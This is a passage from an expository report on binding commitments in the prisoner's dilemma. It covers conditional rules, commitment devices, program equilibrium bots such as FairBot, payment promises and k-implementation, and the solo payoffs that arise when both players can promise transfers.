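D is dominant for Alice, while Bob wants to do whatever she does. Without commitment, they both play D and each get 1. If Alice rules out D, Bob knows she will play C, so he plays C too, because it gets him 2 rather than 0. Alice then gets 2 instead of 1.

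Alice's commitment works because only she would defect at (C,C). In the standard prisoner's dilemma, Bob would defect too. A player who can still choose D will do so, so mutual cooperation requires both players to rule it out. But if Alice has ruled out D, Bob gets 2 by doing the same and 4 by keeping it. The commitment stage is itself a prisoner's dilemma, with "rule out D" in place of C.

Bade and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which each player picks a number from an interval and has exactly one best reply to each choice by the other. At any implementable outcome, at least one player is giving a best reply. If neither were, each player's own restriction would be keeping it from its best reply. Alice could then gain by moving her commitment slightly towards the action she prefers, because Bob's restriction would still keep him from changing his action. The theorem doesn't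 cover games with two actions, but (C,C) in the standard game is not implementable for much the same reason, since neither player is giving a best reply there.

Partial restraint can still help in other games. Bade and colleagues describe two countries that compete for mobile capital and end up with taxes too low for the good of either. Both can do better by limiting the tax rates they allow themselves, though they never reach an efficient outcome. The paper also shows that this inefficiency is typical of games with smooth payoffs.

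Committing in stages, over several rounds, can help players in games with a finite list of actions, though it changes nothing in the interval games of Bade and colleagues. In a game Ishii constructs with five actions per player, one round of commitment without randomizing gets the players at most 2 each, while four rounds can get them 9 and 10. The players take turns giving up tempting options, and each step makes the next one safe. Extra rounds don't help Alice and Bob, who have only one tempting option each, D. Once one of them has given up D, the other has every reason to keep it, so neither goes first.

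In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by going after the stag together, but a hunter who goes alone does badly. *Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) gets a much better result for this game. When commitments carry a small cost and players can also commit to making no further commitments, hunting the stag together is the only equilibrium outcome. The hunters may not even have to commit. Either could have forced the joint hunt by committing to it, so a hunter who avoids the cost by not committing must expect the joint hunt to happen anyway. This removes mistrust, but that would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where Bob would defect even if he trusted Alice completely.

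Repetition makes more of a difference. Renou finds that the power to rule out strategies can lead to efficiency in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose Alice and Bob play the standard game ten times, and Alice binds herself to a rule for responding to Bob by ruling out every plan except cooperating in the first round and then copying his previous move. Bob's best response is to cooperate nine times and defect at the end, which earns him 9 × 2 + 4 = 22. Alice gets 9 × 2 − 1 = 17. Without the commitment, backward induction leaves them both with 0.

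### A rule that answers the other player's action

The one-round version of the rule is "C if you play C, otherwise D". If Alice is bound to it, Bob gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so they both cooperate. Bob hasn't committed to anything and may care only about his own payoff.

The rule works like a payment in kind. Once Bob has cooperated, answering with C lowers Alice's payoff by 2 and raises his by 3, whereas a cash payment of 2 would raise his by only 2.

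Alice can do even better if her rule may include a random draw. Suppose she binds herself to answer D with D, and to answer C with C with probability 0.4 and with D otherwise. If Bob cooperates, his expected payoff is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, which is more than the 0 he gets by defecting. Alice's is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. As she lowers the probability towards 1/3, her expected payoff approaches 10/3 and his approaches 0. So although the game is symmetric, if only one player can bind itself to such a rule, that player can take nearly all the gains.

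She doesn't need to read Bob's action perfectly for the plain matching rule to work. If she reads it correctly with probability *r*, whichever action it is, he cooperates when *r* is above 5/7. The same calculation gives the same threshold for imperfect twins under evidential decision theory, because both cases depend on how reliably one player's action matches the other's.

The main difficulty is timing. Alice has to bind herself to her rule and announce it before Bob acts, then carry it out after he has acted. She can't copy his action if they choose at the same time, as in the standard game, or if she moves first. If she moves second without having bound herself, she will take the 4, and Bob knows it.

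Howard's theory of metagames (1971) was an early attempt to use rules for responding to another player in games where nobody moves last. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the paper on the folk theorem by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, describes how it works. At the lowest level, players choose actions. At each higher level, a player chooses a rule for responding to the other player's choice one level down.

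In the standard game, Alice has four possible rules for responding to an action: always C, always D, match, and do the opposite. If she picks one of these while Bob picks C or D without seeing her choice, cooperation still fails because, when she expects Bob to play C, "always D" brings her 4 and matching only 2. The only equilibrium is "always D" against D. The result changes if Bob can choose a response to each of Alice's four rules. If he picks "C if she matches, D if she does anything else", any rule except matching gets Alice 0 or less, so she matches. Bob's best reply to matching is C, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

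Cooperation becomes possible here because Bob responds to Alice's *rule*. At the lower level he couldn't see her rule, so she had no reason to adopt a cooperative one. Kalai and colleagues suspect that Howard's hierarchy found few applications because it is so complex.

### When two rules refer to each other

If Alice and Bob both bind themselves to match, the rules don't settle the outcome, because they allow both players to cooperate or both to defect. If Alice binds herself to match and Bob binds himself to do the opposite of what she does, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so each price would have to be $50 below the other.

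One solution is to specify what happens when rules clash. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021), the players submit their rules to a computer or a trusted third party. If exactly one pair of actions satisfies both rules, that pair is the outcome. If several do, and one is at least as good for both players as all the others, that one is the outcome, so two matching rules produce cooperation. Any other pair of rules counts as a disagreement, and in the basic model both players then get the worst payoff in the game.

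The result depends heavily on that penalty. The worst payoff in the standard game is −1, but no cell gives −1 to both players, so an outsider would have to destroy some of their winnings to impose it. Bastianello and Ismail note that with four or more players, the penalty is enough to support any combination of actions, because any departure from the plan can be made to cause a disagreement.

Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem without a penalty. Each player picks a "commitment device", which chooses an action for them. The device can depend on which device the other player has picked, but not on the action that device will choose, so every pair of devices leads to exactly one pair of actions. For example, a shop could advertise "$500, or our competitor's *posted* price if that is lower", because a posted price can be read before anyone works out what customers will actually pay.

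Their example for the prisoner's dilemma is a divorce in which each side may hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The players can also do without lawyers, in which case nobody can tell in advance what they will do. Leaving out a second, always aggressive type of lawyer, who amounts to playing D, the standard game becomes:

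| | Bob hires a flexible lawyer | Bob plays C himself | Bob plays D himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice hires a flexible lawyer | 2, 2 | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice plays C herself | −1, 4 | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Alice plays D herself | 0, 0 | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Hiring the flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, and if both players do so, each gets 2. Neither player has to move second or watch what the other does, because the lawyers only have to recognize each other. A player who cooperates without a lawyer does badly, just as Alice did when she bound herself to C unconditionally.

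The commitment folk theorem extends this to every two-player game with a finite number of actions. A payoff pair is individually rational if each player gets at least what the other can't prevent it from getting, which is 0 in the standard game. Kalai and colleagues prove that a single set of devices can support every feasible, individually rational payoff pair as an equilibrium, even though players remain free not to commit.

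The device could give Alice 3 and Bob 0.5 through an even lottery between (C,C), worth 2,2, and (D,C), worth 4,−1. Each player submits a description of this lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and D as a fallback action. If the descriptions match, the device adds the two numbers and keeps only the fractional part of the sum. The players play (C,C) if it is below one half and (D,C) otherwise. As long as one player draws its number at random, the other can't change the odds. If the descriptions differ, both players use their fallbacks and get 0. Bob would prefer a lottery that gives him more, but if he submits a different one while Alice sticks to hers, he gets 0 instead of 0.5.

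The theorem leaves open which equilibrium the players will reach. Alice's favourite lotteries give her close to 10/3, and Bob's give him the same. If each submits a favourite, they are back at mutual defection, and (0,0) is itself one of the equilibria that the theorem allows. Players with devices like these no longer have to worry about cheating, but they still have to agree on how to divide the gains. Kalai and colleagues add that their devices are mathematical constructs and may not be natural in real life.

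### Programs that read each other

Computer programs are perhaps the most natural example, because one program can take another's text as input. Alice and Bob each submit a program that reads the other's program and then outputs C or D. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Tennenholtz named the idea in 2004, but McAfee and another Howard had published the central example in the 1980s.

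One example is a program that plays C if the other program's text is identical to its own and D otherwise. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. If both players submit it, both get 2. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's copy defects and he gets 0 at best, so neither has a reason to switch.

CliqueBot is brittle. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview from 2026, Oesterheld says that a single extra space would break the match. So would writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" instead of "if they are the same, cooperate, else defect". Two people who both want to cooperate and both have the right idea would then defect against each other. LaVictoire and colleagues consider giving the program a list of acceptable partners, but its author would still have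 to anticipate each one.

Looser checks of an opponent's code are easy to game. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

It would be better to check what the other program *does*. But if Alice's program runs Bob's to find out, and Bob's runs Alice's, neither ever finishes. There are two main ways around this.

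Instead of running the opponent's program, LaVictoire and colleagues' FairBot searches for a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as everything provable in arithmetic is true, no program can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with one that defects against it.

FairBot is the matching rule with proof in place of observation. Two FairBots always cooperate, whereas mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally consistent for two matching rules. This follows from Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". A proof of P would contain a proof that each one cooperates, and each would respond by cooperating, so P would be true. The system can prove this from the two programs'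 code, so it can also prove P. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

FairBots cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages, and many pairs cooperate even when they use different formal systems. A FairBot with unlimited power to search for proofs is an idealization, but a FairBot that checks every proof up to some sufficiently large length behaves the same way.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have got 4 by defecting. PrudentBot, from the same paper, also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. So a player that simply commits to C may get −1 even among programs built for cooperation.

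The other repair keeps the simulation but gives it a way to stop. Oesterheld developed this approach in *Robust program equilibrium* and later with Emery Cooper and Vincent Conitzer. In the simplest version, the program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 0.05. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually ends in an outright C, after 19 simulations on average, and every program up the chain copies that C. The program runs a small risk of exploitation, since its outright C sometimes goes to a defector, but a program that always defects gets only 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 against it on average, compared with 2 for cooperating.

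Both repairs seem much more robust than CliqueBot, but it's hard to say exactly what that means. Nash equilibrium doesn't distinguish the three programs, since each forms an equilibrium when paired with itself. Oesterheld says that researchers mostly rely on an intuitive notion of robustness, and that one game theorist found it strange that nobody had made it part of the definition of equilibrium. It also isn't obvious how a robust program should treat a partner who cooperates 95% of the time.

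Modern AI systems raise a further problem, because the text that determines what a neural network does is a long list of numbers from which another agent can learn very little. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have agents act through readable source code instead. A language model reads the opponent's code, writes a response, and revises it using the resulting payoffs and tests of whether the code runs. Lin, Zhu and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who presented related work at NeurIPS in 2025, with first using language models as approximate readers in this way.

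Approximate reading avoids CliqueBot's sensitivity to differences in spacing, but it lacks the guarantee of a proof. Lin and colleagues report success in coordination games and in a cooperative foraging task. This is some evidence that a model can adapt one program to another, but it is weaker evidence about the prisoner's dilemma, where the other side may gain by writing code that looks more cooperative than it is.

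### Timing, disclosure and agreement

Direct commitments can thus produce mutual cooperation without any money changing hands, but only if they are conditional. The conditions make different demands on the players:

| Direct commitment | Result in the standard game | When the committed player acts | What someone has to see | What the players have to agree on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice binds C | −1, 4 | Any time | Nothing; Bob defects anyway | Nothing |
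| Both may rule out actions | 0, 0 | After both have restricted their options | The restrictions | Nothing |
| Alice binds herself to match | 2, 2 | After Bob | Bob sees the rule, then Alice sees his action | Nothing |
| Both hire flexible lawyers | 2, 2 | At the same time as the other | Each lawyer sees the other's type | That both will hire one |
| Both submit CliqueBot | 2, 2 | At the same time as the other | Each program reads the other's text | The exact text |
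| Both submit FairBot | 2, 2 | At the same time as the other | Each program reads and analyses the other's text | That both will use a program of this general sort |

If players commit to rules that respond to each other's rules instead of each other's actions, neither has to act second, but disclosure becomes essential. If Bob can't see how Alice will decide, she can pretend to be cooperative and submit a program that defects. Game theorists disagree about how much a hidden commitment can achieve. Kalai and colleagues cite one paper arguing that secretly instructing an agent can't really change a game's equilibrium, and another arguing that it can change payoffs drastically under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

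Disclosure would be practical for some players. Oesterheld imagines a charity that lets an AI system decide how much to give to other charities and publishes the system's code. People can't publish their own decision-making in this way. Alice can tell Bob her rule, but he has to trust that she will follow it unless someone can hold her to it.

The players can reach the necessary agreement more easily if they can talk first. Kalai and colleagues describe an estate agent's office with a large stack of possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. Without talking, they would probably sign different ones. A short, non-binding conversation fixes this, because once Bob expects Alice to sign a particular contract, he does best to sign it too (as long as it leaves him better off than no sale). A contract that says "we both cooperate", and takes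 effect only if both sign, is a direct commitment of this kind. If a court will enforce it, Alice and Bob can each get 2 without a fee.

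## What a player gains by binding a payment

Suppose Alice can bind herself to pay Bob but can't bind her own action, and Bob can't bind himself to anything. When she bound herself to cooperate outright, she ended up with −1. If she instead binds herself to pay Bob slightly more than 1 for cooperating, she gets almost 3, though she does so by defecting while he cooperates.

### Paying for cooperation without returning it

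Let Alice promise Bob 1.1 if he cooperates, whatever she does herself. The standard game becomes:

| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays C | 0.9, 3.1 | −1, 4 |
| Alice plays D | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice owes him 1.1 whether she plays C or D, so the promise doesn't affect her choice. D is still better for her by 2 if he cooperates and by 1 if he defects. Bob can work this out, so he considers only the bottom row, where C gives him 0.1 and D gives him 0. The only equilibrium is therefore (D,C). As Alice lowers the payment towards 1, her payoff approaches 3 and his approaches 0. At exactly 1 he is indifferent, and (D,D) becomes an equilibrium again.

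In the public-good story behind these numbers, Bob pays 5 for a unit that is worth 4 to each player, and Alice covers his loss of 1. A second unit would cost 5 and be worth 3 to each of them, raising their total gain from 3 to the 4 available at (C,C). But Alice would lose 2 by buying it, and Bob has no way to promise her a contribution.

She could use payments to reach (C,C), but it would be a bad deal for her. Bob can get 4 by defecting against a cooperator, so she would have to pay him at least 2 when both cooperate. To give herself a reason to cooperate, she would also have to owe him at least 4 if she defected while he cooperated. Even with the smallest such payments, she would end up with 0 and he would get 4.

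No scheme of payments from Alice can bring her more than 3. Suppose she plays C with probability *q* in some equilibrium. Her payments can only add to what Bob gets, so he can secure at least 4*q* by defecting. Their combined payoff is at most 4*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + *q*, so she gets at most 3 − 3*q*, which is largest, at 3, when she never cooperates.

The same trick works in many other prisoner's dilemmas. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. If Alice is going to defect, Bob gets S instead of P by cooperating, so his price is P − S. Alice then gets T − (P − S) instead of P. She gains if T + S is greater than 2P, which means the two players get more in total when one cooperates than when neither does.

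This condition doesn't depend on the payoff for mutual cooperation. In the standard game, T + S is 3 and 2P is 0, so the promise is worth making. If a lone cooperator lost 5 instead of 1, Alice would have to pay 5 to gain 4, so she would do better to promise nothing, even though mutual cooperation would still be worth 2 to each player.

### Promises that never fall due

A fee of 1.1 is enough only because Bob expects Alice to defect. If he thinks she will cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* − 1 to him before the fee and defecting is worth 4*q*, so he needs a fee of at least 1 + *q*, which rises the more he expects her to cooperate. She could promise 2.1 in every case, which would make C strictly dominant for him, but she would end up with 1.9.

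Alice can solve this more cheaply by promising Bob 1.1 if he cooperates and she defects, and 2.1 if they both cooperate. Cooperating is then better for him by 0.1 whatever she does, so he no longer has to predict her choice. She still defects, because when he cooperates she gets 2.9 by defecting and −0.1 by cooperating. She therefore never has to pay the 2.1.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study promises of this kind from an outsider. The outsider can reliably promise the players extra money for particular outcomes, but can't change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone. The only assumption about the players is that they never choose a weakly dominated strategy. A promise is a *k*-implementation of an outcome if it makes that outcome the only one the players can reach with undominated strategies, and the outsider pays at most *k* when they reach it.

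In their opening example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, its speed halves, so they get 3 each on the fast one or 2 each on the slow one. To separate them, the outsider promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast provider and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is now dominant for the first agent and the slow one for the second, so they separate and the outsider pays nothing.

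Monderer and Tennenholtz also give a formula for the price of any single outcome, which is the sum of the most each player could gain by switching away from it alone. In the standard game, (D,C) costs 1, since Alice has nothing to gain by switching and Bob would gain 1. The outcome (C,C) costs 4, because each player would gain 2. To bring about (C,C), an outsider could promise each player 2 if both cooperate and promise 1.1 to anyone who cooperates alone. Both players then cooperate, so the outsider never pays the 1.1 but does pay the 4, which is as much as mutual cooperation is worth to the two players together.

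So an outcome has a price of zero exactly when it is already a Nash equilibrium. A promise that nobody has to honour can therefore steer players towards one equilibrium rather than another, as it did with the service providers, and can make Bob's choice independent of his guess about Alice. But an outsider who can only add money can't get Alice and Bob to cooperate for free.

When players randomize, the outsider needs to see more than their actions, because it can't tell from the actions alone whether a player really chose at random. Monderer and Tennenholtz suggest that a system administrator might be able to inspect the algorithms that users submit, including how they randomize. In that case, every equilibrium in randomized strategies also has a price of zero.

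The problem gets harder when the outsider would accept any of several outcomes and wants the cheapest promise that guarantees one of them. Monderer and Tennenholtz argue that finding this promise is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Game Implementation* proves that the problem is NP-hard even with two players, and describes that case as having been a long-standing open question. With more players, it remains NP-hard even if each player has only a few strategies and is affected by only three others.

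### Using a payment to bind an action

Alice can promise to give away her own money if she defects, which the outsider cannot do for her. The bond described earlier, a promise to pay Bob 3, made C strictly dominant for her. Any bond above 2 does the same, and a bond of exactly 2 makes C weakly dominant.

Bob receives the bond whenever Alice defects, whether he has cooperated or not, so it gives him no reason to change his action. He defects, she cooperates, and the payoffs are −1 and 4, exactly as if she had bound herself to cooperate unconditionally. The bond never has to be paid. (Even a bond slightly above 1 leads to this outcome. Since Bob will defect anyway, Alice only has to prefer losing 1 to losing the bond.)

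So a player who can bind payments can also bind cooperation. This gives some support to badger's suspicion that the two powers go together, but they aren't equally useful. Alice ends up 4 worse off if she posts the bond than if she promises Bob about 1 for cooperating.

The matching rule, which brought both players 2, is harder to imitate. The obvious substitute is a bond that she owes only if she defects while Bob cooperates. With a bond of 3, the game becomes:

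| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays C | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Alice plays D | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Alice now wants to match Bob's action, which gets her 2 instead of 1 if he cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if he defects. Bob wants to choose the opposite of Alice's action, which gets him 4 instead of 2 if she cooperates and 2 instead of 0 if she defects. In every cell, one of them would gain by switching, so the game has no equilibrium in which both players choose an action for certain.

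In the only equilibrium, each player chooses C or D with equal probability. Bob then gets 2 from C and 4 × 0.5 = 2 from D. Alice gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from C and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from D, which is slightly more than she gets with no commitment but much less than she gets under the matching rule.

The bond gives Alice a reason to match Bob's action, but she has to choose without knowing it. If she could see his action first, the same bond would get both of them to cooperate. She would answer C with C to avoid paying 3, and D with D because she would owe nothing for it. Bob would therefore choose C, and both would get 2.

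A better-designed schedule of payments wouldn't help her in simultaneous play. If Bob is certain that she will cooperate, he can get at least 4 by defecting. The total at (C,C) is only 4, so he would have to receive all of it to cooperate in equilibrium, leaving her nothing. One-sided payments can make her cooperate, or make her want to match Bob's choice, but they can't reproduce the result of a rule that depends on seeing what he did.

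### What each commitment is worth to Alice

The table below compares what Alice can get from six commitments when Bob can't make any. The payoffs are this report's own calculations for the standard game. Where Bob is indifferent, the table assumes he does what Alice wants, which she could ensure by giving him a little more.

| Alice's commitment | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Total | What Alice needs before she acts |
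|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate whatever Bob does | −1 | 4 | 3 | Nothing |
| Pay 1 if Bob cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 | Nothing |
| Cooperate whatever Bob does, and pay 2 if he cooperates | 0 | 4 | 4 | Nothing |
| Match Bob's action | 2 | 2 | 4 | Knowledge of Bob's action |
| Answer C with C one time in three, otherwise play D | 10/3 | 0 | 10/3 | Knowledge of Bob's action |
| Cooperate only if Bob cooperates and pays 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | Knowledge of Bob's action, and his money |

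If Alice can't see Bob's action first, her best option is to promise him a payment of 1. Binding her own cooperation as well gets the pair to the efficient outcome but leaves her 3 worse off. She gives up the 2 she would have gained by defecting, and she has to promise Bob 2 instead of 1 because he could now take advantage of her cooperation.

If Alice can see Bob's action first, a commitment about her own action becomes much more valuable. She gains less from the plain matching rule than from the one-sided payment, but she gains more from the version with a random draw. That version is wasteful because she takes Bob's share by defecting two times in three, which lowers the total payoff from 4 to 10/3.

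The last commitment avoids the waste by combining the two kinds. Alice binds her own action, as in the matching rule, but now she cooperates only if Bob cooperates and pays her 2. If he does, he ends with 2 − 2 = 0. If he refuses, she defects, and he gets at most 0. The rule makes him cooperate and the payment transfers his gain to her, so she no longer has to defect to get it.

Bob doesn't need the power to bind himself if he pays Alice before she acts. If he could wait until afterwards, he would keep the money. Alice does have to be bound, because otherwise she would take his 2 and defect. No commitment can get her more than 4, because the players' combined payoff is never more than 4 and Bob can guarantee himself at least 0 by defecting.

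### Choosing an action and a payment together

In *It Pays to Pay in Bi-Matrix Games*, Gupta and Schewe (2015) study a leader who announces her own strategy and a payment for the follower if he takes the action she suggests. They start with a travel agent who has no action of her own to commit to. Her customer prefers a Ryan Air flight that is worth $200 to him and $5 to her. An Air India flight is worth $170 to him and $100 to her. She offers him a $30 discount on the Air India flight, he accepts, and her gain rises from $5 to $70.

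In one prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 8 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 10 and the defector loses nothing. The leader binds herself to cooperate and pays the follower 1 to do the same. She ends with −2 and he with 0. Without the payment, both would defect and get −8.

But she would do equally well by defecting and paying him 2 to cooperate, leaving her with −2 and him with −8. In choosing (C,C), she breaks a tie in his favour. Gupta and Schewe call an equilibrium "friendly" if the leader does this, and argue that she should if she expects him to break ties in her favour. Their longer article, *Buying Optimal Payoffs in Bi-Matrix Games* (2018), describes (C,C) with a payment of 1 as the only solution to this game. By their definitions, though, defecting and paying 2 is also a solution, and (C,C) with a payment of 1 is the only friendly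 one.

In the standard game there is no tie to break, since Alice gets 3 by defecting and paying 1, but 0 by cooperating and paying 2. So the 2015 paper's claim that such payments produce socially optimal results in prisoner's dilemmas is too strong. Gupta and Schewe prove a weaker result, that in a friendly equilibrium the follower's action is the efficient response to the leader's strategy. Given that Alice defects, the total payoff is higher if Bob cooperates, but it would be higher still if both cooperated.

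Gupta and Schewe also argue that a leader's promise to pay is easier to believe than her announced strategy, which the follower must already trust her to carry out. If he doubts that she will pay, the two can involve a notary, but Gupta and Schewe think he would be even less likely to trust the strategy. In their example, a powerful country promises not to enter an arms race and offers a weaker one a trade advantage for staying out too. They say the obstacle is trust in the promise not to arm.

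This remark is informal, and their model takes both promises as binding. Still, it points to an advantage of the one-sided payment in the standard game. Bob has to trust Alice to pay, but he doesn't have to trust her word about her action, because she wants to defect anyway.

In games other than the prisoner's dilemma, the power to pay appears to add less when players have more actions. Gupta and Schewe compared average results in small samples of random games with payoffs from −10 to 10. With two actions per player, the leader averaged 1.34 in her best Nash equilibrium, 4.28 when she could bind a strategy and 5.96 when she could also pay. With ten actions each, the figures were 6.72, 9.01 and 9.13. Each comparison used only ten games, so the exact numbers mean little, but payments also shrank as the leader's choices increased in larger samples of 100,000 games each. With more outcomes to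 choose from, she is more likely to find one that already suits both players.

*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends this model to more players and to private information. The leader commits to an action, or to a random choice among actions, and to a payment for each possible outcome. The followers see the commitment and then act. The leader's strategy can't respond to the followers' actions, and the followers can't pay her, so the model covers the first three commitments in the table above but not the last three.

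With two players and no random choices, the leader's best commitment is easy to find. For each outcome, she takes her own payoff and subtracts what the follower would gain by switching. In the standard game, this leaves Alice with 2 − 2 = 0 at (C,C), 4 − 1 = 3 at (D,C), −1 at (C,D) and 0 at (D,D), so she chooses (D,C). Her commitment to D adds nothing, since she would have defected anyway.

In other games she needs both kinds of commitment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give this example, with the leader's payoff first:

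| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Middle | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Leader plays Top | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |

Bottom is strictly dominant for the leader, so without commitment the follower plays Middle and the leader gets 0. She can get more than 0 only at (Bottom, Left).

The leader can't profitably get the follower to play Left with payments alone. If she always plays Bottom, she must pay the follower 2 to play Left instead of Middle, which is all she would gain. Sometimes playing Top would make Middle less attractive, but Top never gives her more than −1, so she won't play it unless something binds her. Binding only her action doesn't work either, because the follower prefers Right to Left unless the leader always plays Top, which gives her −1.

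Now suppose the leader commits to playing Top with probability 1/3 and to paying the follower 1 if the outcome is (Bottom, Left). He expects 2/3 from each of his actions, so he plays Left if he breaks the tie in her favour. She then gets −1 with probability 1/3 and 2 − 1 = 1 with probability 2/3, an average of 1/3.

She does best by playing Top one third of the time. If she plays Top with probability *t* and he plays Left, she averages 2 − 3*t* before paying him. To stop him from choosing Middle, she has to pay an average of 2 − 4*t*, which leaves her with *t*. She therefore gains by playing Top more often, because the payment falls faster than her payoff before paying. Once *t* passes 1/3, his best alternative is Right, and she has to pay an average of 1 − *t* to beat it. That leaves her with 1 − 2*t*, which falls as *t* rises.

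In some games, either kind of commitment also does equally well. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example with these payoffs, the leader's first: 3,0 for (Top, Left), 1,1 for (Top, Right), 2,1 for (Bottom, Left) and 0,0 for (Bottom, Right). Top is dominant for the leader, so without commitment the follower plays Right and she gets 1. If she commits to Bottom, he plays Left, and the payoffs are 2,1. She could instead play Top and promise to pay him 1 for playing Left. He would then be indifferent between Left and Right, and if he chose Left, the payoffs would again be 2,1.

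Having to bind an action can hurt the leader. In matching pennies, where one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't, each player averages 0 by choosing at random. A leader who has to commit to heads or tails loses 1 every time. Payments can't help, because whatever she gives the follower comes out of her own payoff. If she can commit to a random choice, she never does worse than in her best equilibrium without commitment, because she can always bind her strategy from that equilibrium and promise no money.

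Most of the results in Sauerberg and Oesterheld are about how hard it is to find the leader's best commitment. With two players and random choices allowed, a computer can find it quickly by solving one linear program (maximizing a linear formula subject to linear constraints) for each of the follower's actions. With two followers who act at the same time, the problem becomes NP-hard, even if the leader has only one action and chooses only the payments. This holds even if the followers play whichever equilibrium is best for her.

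The problem becomes tractable again if the leader can advise each follower privately. She draws a combination of actions at random, using probabilities she has announced, and tells each follower only their own part. She also promises payments for following the advice. A single linear program then finds her best plan for any number of followers.

The order of commitments also matters. Suppose there are three players, and the second commits after seeing the first player's commitment. If the players can't commit to random choices, the first player's best commitment is still easy to compute. It may involve promising the third player an enormous reward for hurting the second if the second doesn't cooperate. As with the outsider's promise to the service users, the threat works without anyone having to pay. If the players can commit to random choices, computing the first player's best commitment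 is NP-hard.

Being able to promise payments makes the leader's problem harder when she doesn't know the follower's preferences, only how likely each possibility is. If she can bind only an action, she can work out how each type of follower would respond to each of her actions and choose the one with the best average result. Once she can also promise payments, finding the best commitment is NP-hard under standard assumptions in complexity theory. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that her problem includes that of a shop setting prices for several goods when each customer wants only one and the shop doesn't know which. Some followers will refuse a small payment, but with a large one she overpays those who would have accepted less.

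## When both players can promise payments

Alice did so well by paying Bob to cooperate because he couldn't promise anything in return. If he can make promises too, he can aim for the same payoff of 3 that she got. But their payoffs never add up to more than 4, so at least one of them must get less than 3.

Jackson and Wilkie's model has two stages. In the first, Alice and Bob simultaneously announce how much each will pay the other at each of the four outcomes. A payment can be zero but not negative, so neither can declare that the other owes them money. Both announcements are public and binding. In the second stage, they choose C or D, knowing how the promises have changed the game. They can't commit to these actions in advance, so the actions must form an equilibrium of the changed game. The promises must also be best responses to each other, which was assumed in the earlier arithmetic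 on mutual promises of 2.

### Would the players promise each other 2?

Suppose Bob has promised Alice 2 if she cooperates. If she promises him the same, they both cooperate and she gets 2. Jackson and Wilkie consider a different promise, in which she pays Bob slightly more than 1 for each contribution, no matter which of them makes it. At 1.1 per contribution, and with Bob's promise still in force, the game becomes:

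| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays C | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Alice plays D | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

D is now strictly dominant for Alice. Bob expects her to defect, so he cooperates, because that gives him 0.1 instead of 0. Alice ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, and her payoff approaches 3 as she lowers the payment towards 1.

Her payment for Bob's contribution buys his cooperation, as it did when only she could make promises. She also promises to pay Bob if she herself contributes. That payment would return part of what Bob offered her for cooperating, so she no longer wants to cooperate and never has to pay it. Without this second promise, (C,D) would also be an equilibrium, and she would get only 1 there.

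Bob can do the same to her, so a promise of 2 is not a best response to a promise of 2. Bigger promises don't help either, because Alice can cancel them by adding to her own promise, at every outcome, exactly what Bob has promised her. She can then also make him the one-sided offer that is worth nearly 3 to her, as if he had promised nothing.

### Solo payoffs

A player's solo payoff is the most it can secure when only that player can promise transfers. If its promises create a game with several equilibria, the player can be sure only of its payoff in the equilibrium that is worst for it. In the standard game, each player's solo payoff is 3.

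With two players, each can always cancel the other's offer, so a pair of promises can be an equilibrium only if both players get at least their solo payoffs. Jackson and Wilkie show that an equilibrium of the base game survives when players can make promises if and only if it meets this same condition. The players can then support it by promising nothing. If one player deviates by making a promise, that player is the only one promising, and gets no more than the solo payoff if the worst equilibrium for that player follows.

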